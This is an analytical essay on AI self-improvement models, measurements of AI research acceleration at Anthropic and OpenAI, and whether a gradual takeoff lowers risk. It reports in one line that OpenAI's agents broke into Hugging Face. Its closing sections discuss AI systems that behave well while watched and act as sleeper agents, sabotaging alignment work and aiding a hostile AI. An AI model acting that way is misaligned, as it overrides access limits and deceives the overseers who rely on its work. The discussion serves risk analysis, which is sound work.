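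Human population and technology once formed a similar loop. The economist Michael Kremer found in 1993 that for most of the past million years, the population's growth rate was roughly proportional to its size. More people had more ideas, which improved technology enough to feed even more people. The acceleration ended in the twentieth century, when people in richer countries chose to have fewer children, so better technology no longer led to more researchers. An AI loop could also end if better software stopped leading to more research effort.

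### How r changes the outcome

Suppose AI already does all the research, β is 0.5, and the first doubling of A takes four months. Each doubling then takes 0.93 times as long as the one before if r is 1.2, the same time if r is 1, and 1.07 times as long if r is 0.8. Ten doublings multiply A by about a thousand.

| r | Gain after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
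| 1.2 | 9-fold | 170-fold | 10,000-fold | 30 months |
| 1 | 8-fold | 64-fold | 512-fold | 40 months |
| 0.8 | 7-fold | 36-fold | 146-fold | 56 months |

The three cases look much alike for the first year, but by the end of the third year the fastest is about 70 times ahead of the slowest. A company would find it hard to tell early on which case it was in, because it would have to distinguish sevenfold growth from ninefold, and published estimates of recent growth in software efficiency range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year.

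If r stayed at 1.2, A would become infinite after about 60 months. Nobody expects this, because software must eventually approach some limit. The equation could still describe the years before then, and a thousandfold gain might come well before the limit.

Takeoff could also be extremely fast with r below 1 and no intelligence explosion, because handing the research to AI might increase R enormously at the outset. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that companies could soon run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers. Suppose people had been doubling A every four months and automation suddenly multiplied research effort by 1,000. With r at 0.8 and β still at 0.5, progress would become about 16 times faster. Each doubling would take longer than the last, but the first would take about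 eight days and the first ten about three and a half months in total.

Steady progress could be dramatic too. With r at exactly 1, software in the example improves eightfold every year. Smith (2026) argues in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* that at its current pace, AI would become superhuman in most fields within a fairly small number of years, so people may be paying too much attention to whether progress will accelerate.

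### When computing power runs short

A thousand times as many AI researchers might not do a thousand times as much research, because they have to test their ideas by training models, which requires chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other runs that didn't directly produce a released model. Better software doesn't increase the number of chips, so most of the new researchers could spend their time waiting for chips to run their experiments.

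How much this would slow them down depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. It is the percentage by which a cost-conscious company changes the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. If the elasticity is above 1, plenty of one input can largely make up for a shortage of the other. If it is below 1, the scarce input limits output, however plentiful the other is.

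The figures in the table come from the standard formula for this, with computing power for experiments held fixed and researchers initially accounting for a third of research costs. In another cited estimate, researchers' salaries made up roughly the same share of the cost of training recent models.

| Elasticity of substitution | Research effort with 10 times the researchers | With 1,000 times | With unlimited researchers |
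|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.0 times | 126 times | No ceiling |
| 1 | 2.2 times | 10 times | No ceiling |
| 0.8 | 1.9 times | 3.6 times | 5.1 times |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 1.5 times | 1.5 times |

An elasticity of 1 sets no ceiling on research effort, but effort would rise only with the cube root of the number of AI researchers, so r would have to exceed 3 for progress to accelerate. With any elasticity below 1, extra researchers would eventually add almost nothing. *(Artificial) Intelligence saturation and the future of work* applies the same reasoning to the whole economy and predicts that the returns to more intelligence will level off because physical work and equipment can't grow as fast as intelligence.

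Forethought replies that better algorithms also reduce the computing needed for each experiment. If doubling A halves that amount, the same chips can run twice as many experiments. The numbers of researchers and experiments then both grow with A, and r again has to exceed only 1. This reply works well if researchers can learn what they need from models of a fixed size, but not if they have to test ideas on models close to the largest size and companies keep using their efficiency gains to make those models larger.

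Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to settle the matter in 2025 by looking at how AI companies had responded to changes in the relative price of researchers and computing. The two looked like good substitutes in one version of their analysis but strong complements in another, which assumed that experiments must grow along with the largest models. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

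Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025) estimated that algorithmic progress in pretraining, the first stage of training a language model, had been about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Some improvements therefore seem to help only with a lot of computing power, and might be much less useful if the supply of chips stopped growing. But researchers may have looked for such improvements because they expected to have more chips every year. With fewer chips, they might have found algorithms that suited smaller models.

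The estimate in the lowest row of the table also seems too low for very capable AI. It limits the speedup to 50% even with an unlimited number of researchers, but it assumes they are no better than the current ones. Better researchers could choose more informative experiments and catch mistakes before wasting a long training run. Past data can't show how much superhuman researchers would help, because it all comes from human teams.

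The supply of chips would not stay fixed either, because more capable AI earns more money, which companies can spend on computing and data. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in their fullest model. It is probably slower than the software loop, since data centres and chip factories take years to build. A shortage of computing could therefore turn an explosion lasting months into an acceleration lasting years, which would allow more of the warning that supporters of gradual takeoff expect.

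### How long each generation takes

The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, but a better AI system has to be designed, trained and put to work before it can help build its successor. Forethought calls the length of this cycle the generation time. If the generation time can't fall below three months, there can be at most four generations a year, and software efficiency can't become infinite in finite time.

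Growth could still speed up greatly. If four successive generations in one year improved efficiency by factors of 2, 4, 8 and 16, the total gain would be about a thousandfold. A minimum generation time prevents growth from becoming infinite in a finite time, but people living through the fastest period might hardly notice the difference.

Companies could shorten the loop by using more efficient algorithms to finish training sooner, but they would give up the stronger model those algorithms could have produced in the original time. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement (2026)* models the time each loop takes, along with the boost that stronger AI gives to research and the rate at which further improvement gets harder. Two companies with the same r could therefore progress at very different speeds if one took three months to train and test each model and the other took a year.

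### Four sets of models

Tom Davidson's 2023 model was an influential early attempt to quantify how AI could improve AI. It is "compute-centric" because it treats AI's abilities as depending on effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by software efficiency. In 2025, Forethought focused on what software improvements could do alone. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues asked whether the feedback from AI to AI research was already strong enough to sustain an acceleration. Two months later, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas compared AI progress with research spending.

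| Model | Main assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2023 | AI gradually takes over work on chips and software while spending also grows | About three years from AI able to do 20% of jobs to AI able to do all of them |
| Forethought, 2025 | AI does all AI research with a fixed supply of chips | r is probably above 1, so progress would probably accelerate |
| Cunningham and colleagues, 2026 | AI and people share the research | The feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself |
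| Garicano and Imas, 2026 | Research spending measures the effort behind AI progress | Ideas are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely |

Davidson's takeoff is fast partly because of his central assumption, a guess that AI able to do every job would take about 10,000 times as much effective compute to train as AI able to do 20% of jobs. More spending, better chips and better software would all help close that gap, and AI would speed up that progress as it took over more tasks. A larger gap would mean a slower takeoff even if r stayed the same.

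Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the loop as it works now. They put r at about 1, since software efficiency and research effort had each roughly tripled every year. They also estimate that each doubling of software efficiency adds about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined index on which GPT-6 Astra scored 167.

If r is 1, the loop sustains itself when those 4.5 points are enough to double research effort, which means each point must add about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than its predecessor, Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet this condition if replacing Opus 4.7 with Opus 4.8 raised its research productivity by 15%.

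They found almost no direct evidence of the real figure, so they estimated it roughly. When Anthropic released its coding tool Claude Code in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's engineers later reported that Claude made them four times as productive, and over roughly the same period the company's score on the index rose by 16 points. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded. At that rate, doubling software efficiency raises research effort by a little under 50%, which is too little to keep progress accelerating without more people or chips.

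Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very probably overestimated their gain, so the true figure could be well below 9%. But an average over the whole period would not show any recent increase. If all of the fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, each point would have added about 19%, which is above the threshold. The researchers think the effect is growing and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

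Two of them added in a 2026 note for METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, that their calibration is "very loose". According to *Iron Makes Iron*, METR has since estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. But Naam thinks the loop would have to be 5–10 times stronger to sustain itself (*Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*).

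Forethought and Cunningham and colleagues disagree less than their results suggest. Forethought considers what would happen once AI could do all the research, when every doubling of software efficiency might double research effort. Cunningham and colleagues measure a period in which people still do much of the research, and each doubling of efficiency raises research effort by less than 50%. The loop could be too weak now but become strong enough later, even if r never changed.

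### The evidence for r

Forethought compared the growth in software efficiency with the growth in the number of human researchers in the field. It gave most weight to language models, whose training efficiency doubled about every eight months between 2012 and 2023 (95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months). An informal analysis of the cost of running language models gave a doubling time of 3.6 months. Forethought settled on a doubling time of about six months for efficiency in both training and running them.

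Research effort is also hard to measure. If it tripled each year, a six-month doubling time would give an r of about 1.3, and the interval of 5 to 14 months would give values from 1.5 down to 0.5. If effort only doubled each year, six months would give an r of 2. Counting only researchers probably overstates r, because it leaves out the rapid growth in computing power for experiments. The estimate could also be too low if it counts only efficiency gains, because many software advances gave AI entirely new abilities.

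In a second Forethought paper from 2025, Davidson and Thomas Houlden used a range for r of 0.4 to 3.6, centred on about 1.2. They estimated a roughly 60% chance that automating AI research would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. These estimates depend heavily on judgement about r and other quantities that nobody has measured well.

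The r of 1 in Cunningham and colleagues is no more certain. It is based on a 2024 estimate of pretraining progress and later figures for the growth of AI companies' staff and the world's supply of AI chips. Other estimates they cite for growth in software efficiency range from 1.5-fold a year for small models to tenfold a year when every stage of training is included. If research effort tripled each year, those figures would imply an r between 0.4 and 2.1.

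That range is wide enough to reverse their conclusion. If r is 2.1, each point on the index would have to add only about 7% to research effort for the acceleration to sustain itself, which is less than the 9% they estimate. If r is 0.4, each point would have to add nearly 50%. Their result is better evidence about which quantities matter than about how close AI companies are to an explosion.

Garicano and Imas used spending data, and Smith summarises their finding as diminishing returns, with each unit of AI progress costing more than the last. They also estimated an economic model and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This is evidence against an explosion, but its strength depends on how quickly the difficulty is rising, because even the values of r above that lead to acceleration allow for ideas getting harder to find.

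Computer chips illustrate the difference. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took over 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so ideas had become harder to find. Over the same four decades or so, however, the number of transistors doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled only about four times, which puts r for chips at around 5. If chips could have done their own research and nothing else had held them back, progress would have accelerated.

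Spending is also an imperfect measure of effort, because computing keeps getting cheaper while researchers' wages don't. The same budget can buy more or less research from one year to the next, depending on how a company divides it between computing and wages. Figures for the whole economy are even harder to apply to AI research. The magazine Asterisk published an argument that researchers still produce valuable innovations at historical rates, but that markets have become worse at turning them into productivity. If so, slow economic growth is weak evidence of how fast an AI company's researchers are running out of ideas.

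### Acceleration that stops or stays narrow

Even if r is above 1 when AI takes over the research, it may not stay above 1. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to improve some parts of the process much more than others, which could make growth speed up only briefly. Suppose AI can improve a step that uses 80% of the computing needed to train a model, but not the other 20%. Making that step ten times more efficient makes training as a whole 3.6 times more efficient. Making it a hundred times more efficient makes training 4.8 times more efficient, and further improvements to that step can't raise this above 5.

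Progress could also accelerate in AI research but not in most other work. AI learns most easily where a computer can check the answer, as it often can in mathematics and programming, so it may become extremely good at optimising algorithms while remaining much less useful for jobs where success is slow or hard to judge. Cunningham and colleagues consider this narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one, though a narrow system might discover a method that improves everything else.

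The case for expecting a gradual takeoff would be weaker if AI progress first sped up mainly inside AI companies. World output, the measure used in Paul Christiano's test, might then change little until a discovery at one of those companies made AI capable of almost everything. An intelligence explosion that needed new chips, new data and income from many industries would be much more visible from outside.

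AI companies could answer some of these questions without revealing how their models work. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their software efficiency is growing and how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI. The best test of the computing bottleneck would be to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress, but that would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress their teams would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

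## Measurements of AI research speeding up

How soon AI could drive its own improvement depends partly on how much it already speeds up research. Several groups have tried to measure this by running randomised trials with programmers, tracking the test scores of new models and examining AI companies' internal records. The trials are the most carefully controlled, though programming is only one part of AI research.

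### Trials with programmers

In July 2025 METR published a trial in which 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks on large open-source projects. They had contributed to these projects for about five years on average. METR chose at random whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, and the Claude models of early 2025. The programmers expected AI to cut the time a task took by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

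The trial was small, and its 95% confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% extra time, so the true slowdown may have been slight. The programmers also knew their projects so well that an AI assistant had little to add. The 19% slowdown can't be used to judge current tools. But the trial is good evidence that skilled people can misjudge whether AI is helping them, which matters because much of the evidence from AI companies is employees' own estimates.

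METR started a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools, and reported on it in February 2026. Programmers from the first trial now took about 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones about 4% less, but neither result clearly differed from zero. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers told METR that they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. AI probably helped most with those tasks, so the trial probably understated its benefit. Some participants also ran several AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step work on their own) at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took. METR called the data unreliable and thought AI was probably speeding programmers up more than it had in early 2025.

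### The time horizon

METR also measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person needs. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that models soon get nearly everything right on any single test, so no single test can show a long trend. METR therefore combined three sets of tasks, ranging from programming steps that take a few seconds to research problems on which an expert can make progress for eight hours.

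A model with a five-hour horizon can be trusted only with much shorter tasks. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives the model's horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate, but only 27 minutes at 80%. On the kind of curve METR fits to its results, the model would reach 95% only on tasks of about two minutes.

In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR revised its task set and found that horizons had recently been growing much faster than its original estimate:

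| Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 (original estimate) | About 7 months | 3-fold |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

The growth rate depends on the models and dates included. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the same update, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year. It also predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Companies had been moving computing power into reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. They could increase its share quickly while it was small, but not once it made up a large part of their spending. If that is right, some of the acceleration came from a one-time shift.

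The time horizon can't show what has happened since. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a horizon of at least 16 hours, but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because its tasks aren't long enough. Measurements below that limit are also rough. A correction in March had lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

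The research group Epoch AI builds its Epoch Capabilities Index by estimating an ability for each model and a difficulty for each test that together best explain the scores. Epoch can then compare two models even if they have no tests in common, as long as other models have taken both sets. The index has no natural upper limit, because Epoch can keep adding harder tests.

Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, roughly 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year. With data up to September 2026, Epoch put the rise since September 2024 at 14 points a year.

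AI research assistants can't have caused much of the acceleration in 2024, because AI tools still slowed programmers down a year later in METR's first trial. A more likely cause is that companies learned to train models to reason at length before answering. A clear acceleration in the index therefore isn't enough to show that AI has started to speed up its own development.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

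Outsiders can usually test only the models that companies release. In 2026 Anthropic let METR examine unreleased models too, along with much of the company's internal data. METR published its findings on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

METR's staff worked on the estimate for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts their effort at the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. They held about 15 interviews and studied test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI inside Anthropic. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing the data.

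METR's main figure comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Scores for Anthropic's models grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

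The estimate depends heavily on models the public hasn't seen. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent ones, which finished training between July and October. Anthropic reported an acceleration of 1.7 times in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 (the technical document published with the model), and adding newer models raised the estimate to 1.9. On his blog thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at released models could still argue for a single jump with Mythos and no change in the rate of progress before or after it.

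The estimate also changes with the method. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across different ways of analysing the tests, and only 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. Bot Mutiny reports that METR had two possible explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or the company may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. If the first explanation is right, the acceleration is partly an illusion, because scores that were too low around October 2025 would make growth look too slow before that date and too fast after it.

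#### How much of it AI caused

METR was confident that the acceleration didn't come from training compute growing faster. It tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is now twice as fast as before, AI alone would have made it about 1.8 times as fast. METR thought other causes had been more important in late 2025. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026, it also credited human researchers with the gains it could identify.

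Anthropic's employees reported much larger effects. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's best internal model estimated on average that it made them around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double their estimate for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered these answers very weak evidence because people had put little effort into them and because speeding up employees doesn't speed up the whole company as much. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey in May for its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

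A twelvefold gain for individuals could be consistent with a doubling for the company. Suppose that employees' own work takes up 60% of the time needed to improve a model, and waiting for experiments and training runs takes up the other 40%. If AI makes the employees' part 12 times faster, the 60% shrinks to 5%, and the whole process takes 45% as long as before. Progress is then 2.2 times as fast. Even if the employees' part took no time at all, progress would be only 2.5 times as fast.

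METR saw no sign that a lack of computing power, data or new algorithms would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. But it wasn't confident about this, because its view of these bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more information.

#### What METR could not publish

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's conclusions depended on the missing evidence, and it was allowed to tell readers this and that the evidence had been removed. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the decision in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He accepted that removing them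 made METR's work harder to check.

The public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement more than METR thinks ideal. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR's staff disagreed about how to interpret the evidence. But METR doesn't seem to have been looking for a dramatic result. Mowshowitz says that its team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and METR's published reasons for doubting one were sound. Ideas get harder to find, and AI progress had relied on ever more computing power, so doubling the pace of progress without a faster increase in computing power should take a very large increase in something else. The hidden evidence apparently persuaded most of the team anyway, and several forecasters moved their dates for powerful AI earlier after reading the public version.

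METR listed reasons it might still be wrong in either direction. The index consists of tasks whose answers are easy to check, and Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look more impressive. On the other hand, some growth rates seemed to have increased again very recently, and the index had sometimes risen more slowly than AI's effects in the real world.

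### Anthropic's own estimates

In a public report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. A private version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was just below a twofold speedup, which Anthropic thought more likely to be too high than too low, though it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

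In September, Anthropic still reported no sustained twofold acceleration caused by AI. Its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5. This doesn't directly contradict METR's figure of about two, which includes acceleration from all causes. If AI is responsible for 80% of that acceleration, AI alone accounts for a speed-up of about 1.8. But the 80% is a guess, and the uncertainty in each of these estimates is much larger than the difference between 1.8 and 2.

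Whether the figure is above or below two matters mainly because of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for handling dangerous capabilities. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, on her reading, Anthropic had already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". In November McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He promised a report in the coming weeks with the company's own analysis, including its position under the policy.

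### OpenAI's measurements

*Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), the first of two OpenAI reports on how its researchers use AI, announced that the company had an "automated research intern". OpenAI meant a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research staff were running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Experiments per researcher had also reached a record, but so had the supply of computing power, which could also explain the increase.

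OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge how often agents succeeded and how long each task would have taken a person, leaving out cases where the outcome was unclear. People had intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours, so many of the successes were partly the work of the person supervising the agent.

The second report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026), gives figures for how often agents finished tasks without help. Between March and October, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegated. If researchers learned to choose tasks that suited the agents, the success rate would rise even with the same model.

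Success varied a great deal with the type of work:

| Type of work | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

Even in October, OpenAI's agents failed on slightly more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks. METR had estimated a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours for Mythos Preview, a model it tested in March. The models and methods differ, but a large part of the gap probably comes from the tasks. METR's tasks have clear instructions and a definite way to score the result, while a researcher's request may be vague and depend on internal software the agent doesn't know well. Horizons measured on clearly specified tasks probably overstate how much real research a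 model can do alone.

OpenAI's spending figures show that its researchers have taken up agents quickly. The median researcher used about $2,400 worth of AI a day in October at list prices, up from $1,500 in September. These figures measure effort, and the company didn't claim that research was speeding up in proportion. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that agents still had trouble planning experiments and apparently finished work could contain mistakes that took people a long time to correct.

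OpenAI also asked 101 research employees what they would give up for three months to keep their most advanced coding agents. The median answer was up to 40% of their team or 30% of its computing power. Taken literally, the first figure means a team of 60 with the agents was worth a team of 100 without them, so the agents multiplied the team's effective size by about 1.7, far below twelve. This question is also hypothetical, but it may be a better guide than asking people how many times faster they feel, because it makes them compare AI with something they would miss.

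### Why Anthropic seems to have sped up more

*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news article on the November publication, reports that OpenAI has improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its internal version of Epoch's index. That is about 17% faster than Epoch's trend of 14 points a year since late 2024. METR found Anthropic improving 90% faster than before.

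Much of this difference may come from the baseline. METR compared Anthropic with its own past, but OpenAI's figure is shown next to a trend for the best models from all companies, and that trend had already accelerated in 2024. OpenAI's 16.4 points a year would also count as a doubling compared with the rate of about 8 points a year before April 2024.

A company that starts behind can also speed up a lot while catching up. Suppose the industry's best models improve by 14 points a year, and one company goes from 10 points a year to 19. Its pace has risen 1.9-fold, but is only 36% faster than the industry's. METR's figure, which included other companies' models, was lower, at 1.4, as you would expect if something like this had happened at Anthropic.

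The two companies may also include different tests in their versions of the index. In the summer, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. That pause can explain only a small part of the gap over a year, though OpenAI kept some other work on hold for longer.

Anthropic may really be getting more out of AI than OpenAI is. To find out, someone would have to run the same tests on both companies' unreleased models and compare each company with its own record over the same dates. Until then, the results support the claim that AI progress is somewhat faster than in 2025 more strongly than the claim that it has doubled across the industry.

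### Naam's objections

In September 2026, before METR's assessment and OpenAI's second report, the technology writer Ramez Naam made a sceptical case in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*. He argued that if AI were already speeding up its own development, measurements of research should show it, but he read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. He also argued that the loop from better AI to faster research was still 5–10 times too weak to sustain itself.

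The November figures are a good answer to his first point. A rise from 23% to 46% in seven months isn't flat, although OpenAI warns that the choice of tasks changed, so the real improvement could be smaller. In METR's defense, Naam was also looking at public evidence, while METR's result depends on models that were still secret.

Naam's second point, that the loop is still too weak, holds up better. Cunningham and colleagues' threshold, if r is 1, was a gain of about 15% in research effort for each point on the index. Suppose AI has made Anthropic's progress 1.8 times as fast while its score rose by the 16 points they used. If progress rises in proportion to research effort, each point has added about 3.7% to effort, a quarter of the threshold. If researchers duplicate so much of one another's work that effort must triple to make progress 1.8 times as fast, each point has added about 7%,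 half of the threshold. This calculation is rough, and Anthropic's score has probably risen further since, which would make the effect of each point smaller. But a doubling of the pace at Anthropic is compatible with Naam's claim.

Other sceptics doubt that the loop can ever become strong enough for the most dramatic scenarios. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* considers a forecast in which AI raises the pace of AI progress from twice to 100 times normal within a few years, including the time that experiments take, and calls it very unlikely. METR's estimate suggests that one company may have reached twice the normal pace. That is very little evidence about whether 100 times is possible, because at that pace even a small step that AI couldn't shorten would hold progress back.

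### A one-off gain or a compounding one

Anthropic could have made two years of progress in one year in very different ways. It might have switched to a faster pace in October 2025 and stayed there, or its pace might have risen steadily throughout the year. The table shows an example of each, measured in years of progress at the earlier pace:

| Months since the change | One-off doubling: pace | One-off doubling: total progress | Rising pace: pace | Rising pace: total progress |
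|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.75 |
| 12 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 18 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3.75 |
| 24 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

After 12 months, total progress is the same in both cases, but in the second the company is improving three times as fast as it used to. At six months, the two cases differ by only a quarter of a year's progress, or about 3.5 points on an index that rises 14 points a year. With only a few new models to test, an evaluator could easily miss that difference. By 24 months it would be obvious.

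The evidence on whether the pace is still rising is mixed. Anthropic's figure in the Haiku 5.5 system card was 1.7, while METR, which included newer models, got 1.9. A rising pace could explain the difference, but the difference is small compared with the margin of error. METR also thought that AI's share of the acceleration was growing. But non-AI causes seem to have contributed a lot in late 2025, and some of the benefit of AI is a one-time gain from companies going from hardly using agents to using them all day.

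Even a rising pace of research wouldn't prove that AI was responsible, because companies are also adding chips and staff. For the gains to compound, each new model has to speed up work on the next one by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. A company could test this by randomly assigning research teams either its newest model or the previous one, then comparing their progress with the same staff and computing power. Similar or larger gains from each successive model would be strong evidence of compounding, while shrinking gains would suggest a one-off speedup.

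Such a trial would run into the same trouble as METR's second one, because few of the researchers would willingly give up their newest model for an experiment. In an OpenAI survey reported by Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026), 27 of 28 researchers preferred their newest internal model to a 2024 model plus the help of a mid-career engineer. Outsiders can look for effects they can measure without company records. Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush did this for METR in August 2026, examining whether public discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms had accelerated.

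As long as people supply the ideas and AI carries them out, human judgement limits how far research can speed up, however fast the coding becomes. OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with all the main ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they described working out some ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One said that his own main idea had worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers who worked on later stages of training and on safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named for both models.

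## How much a gradual takeoff lowers the risk

In a gradual takeoff, people would have AI systems capable of serious research for some years before any system could overpower humanity. How much this lowers the risk depends on how people and those systems would use the time. Even a few years could make a great difference if the systems helped reduce it, but if they only seemed to help, people might keep giving them more responsibility during those years.

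### Alexander's case for optimism

In *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)*, Scott Alexander explained why his estimate of AI risk in March 2023 was about 33% and not much higher. He accepted, for the sake of argument, that an AI might pursue a single inhuman goal and become clever enough to invent a weapon that kills everyone at once. But this "world-killer" would have to invent its weapon alone and in secret, because people would switch it off if they noticed. Even Albert Einstein or John von Neumann couldn't have done that, so Alexander expected AI as clever as they were to arrive before world-killers. He suggested imagining genius-level AI in the 2030s and world-killers in the 2040s.

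He gave several reasons why people could get useful work out of the systems in between. The systems might answer questions without having goals of their own. Their goals might match ours in the kinds of situation their training covered, and people could limit their use to those situations. Even if their goals conflicted with ours, they might be so much weaker than humanity that people could bargain with them or force them to help.

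Alexander described four ways in which such systems could reduce the danger:

- Millions of them, each as clever as Einstein and thinking much faster than a person, might solve the alignment problem.
- Engineers could watch how each generation fails and build up a set of remedies, as long as a remedy for one generation works at least roughly for the next.
- The failures might frighten people into slowing AI development down.
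- The systems could prepare defences. If they noticed that a certain virus could be turned into a far deadlier one, they could develop vaccines before any hostile AI was able to use it.

The helpers would also work under much better conditions than a hostile system. People would give them computing power, data and any experiments they needed, while the hostile system would have to hide everything it did. Alexander thought that AI able to prevent human extinction under the best conditions would arrive before an AI able to cause it under the worst.

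Defenders may still fail under good conditions, because they have to prepare for every serious weapon and an attacker needs only one that they missed. Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), points out that a single power-hungry system might hold humanity hostage even if nearly all the others were aligned. One of his examples is a weapon based on mirror life, organisms built from mirror images of the usual biological molecules. A general solution to alignment would avoid this problem, but only if every developer of powerful AI used it.

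### Systems that behave well while people watch

Pessimists can accept Alexander's whole sequence of events and still doubt that a gradual takeoff lowers the risk. He set out their argument using the example of an American during the Cold War who secretly wants the Soviet Union to win. A clever one would behave like a patriot, spend years getting a job at the CIA and wait for a chance to pass on secrets, rather than announce his views or attack an army base. Few people could keep this up, because they get tired, make friends and lie badly. An AI whose training had accidentally given it the wrong goal might be much better at it.

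If the intermediate systems were sleeper agents of this kind, each form of help would fail. Their solution to alignment would be convincing but wrong. Engineers would find faults only in systems too stupid to hide them. The public would see no frightening failures, because failing in public doesn't serve any plausible goal. Systems asked to protect people against a future world-killer would secretly be on its side, and might even help build it while appearing to do ordinary AI research.

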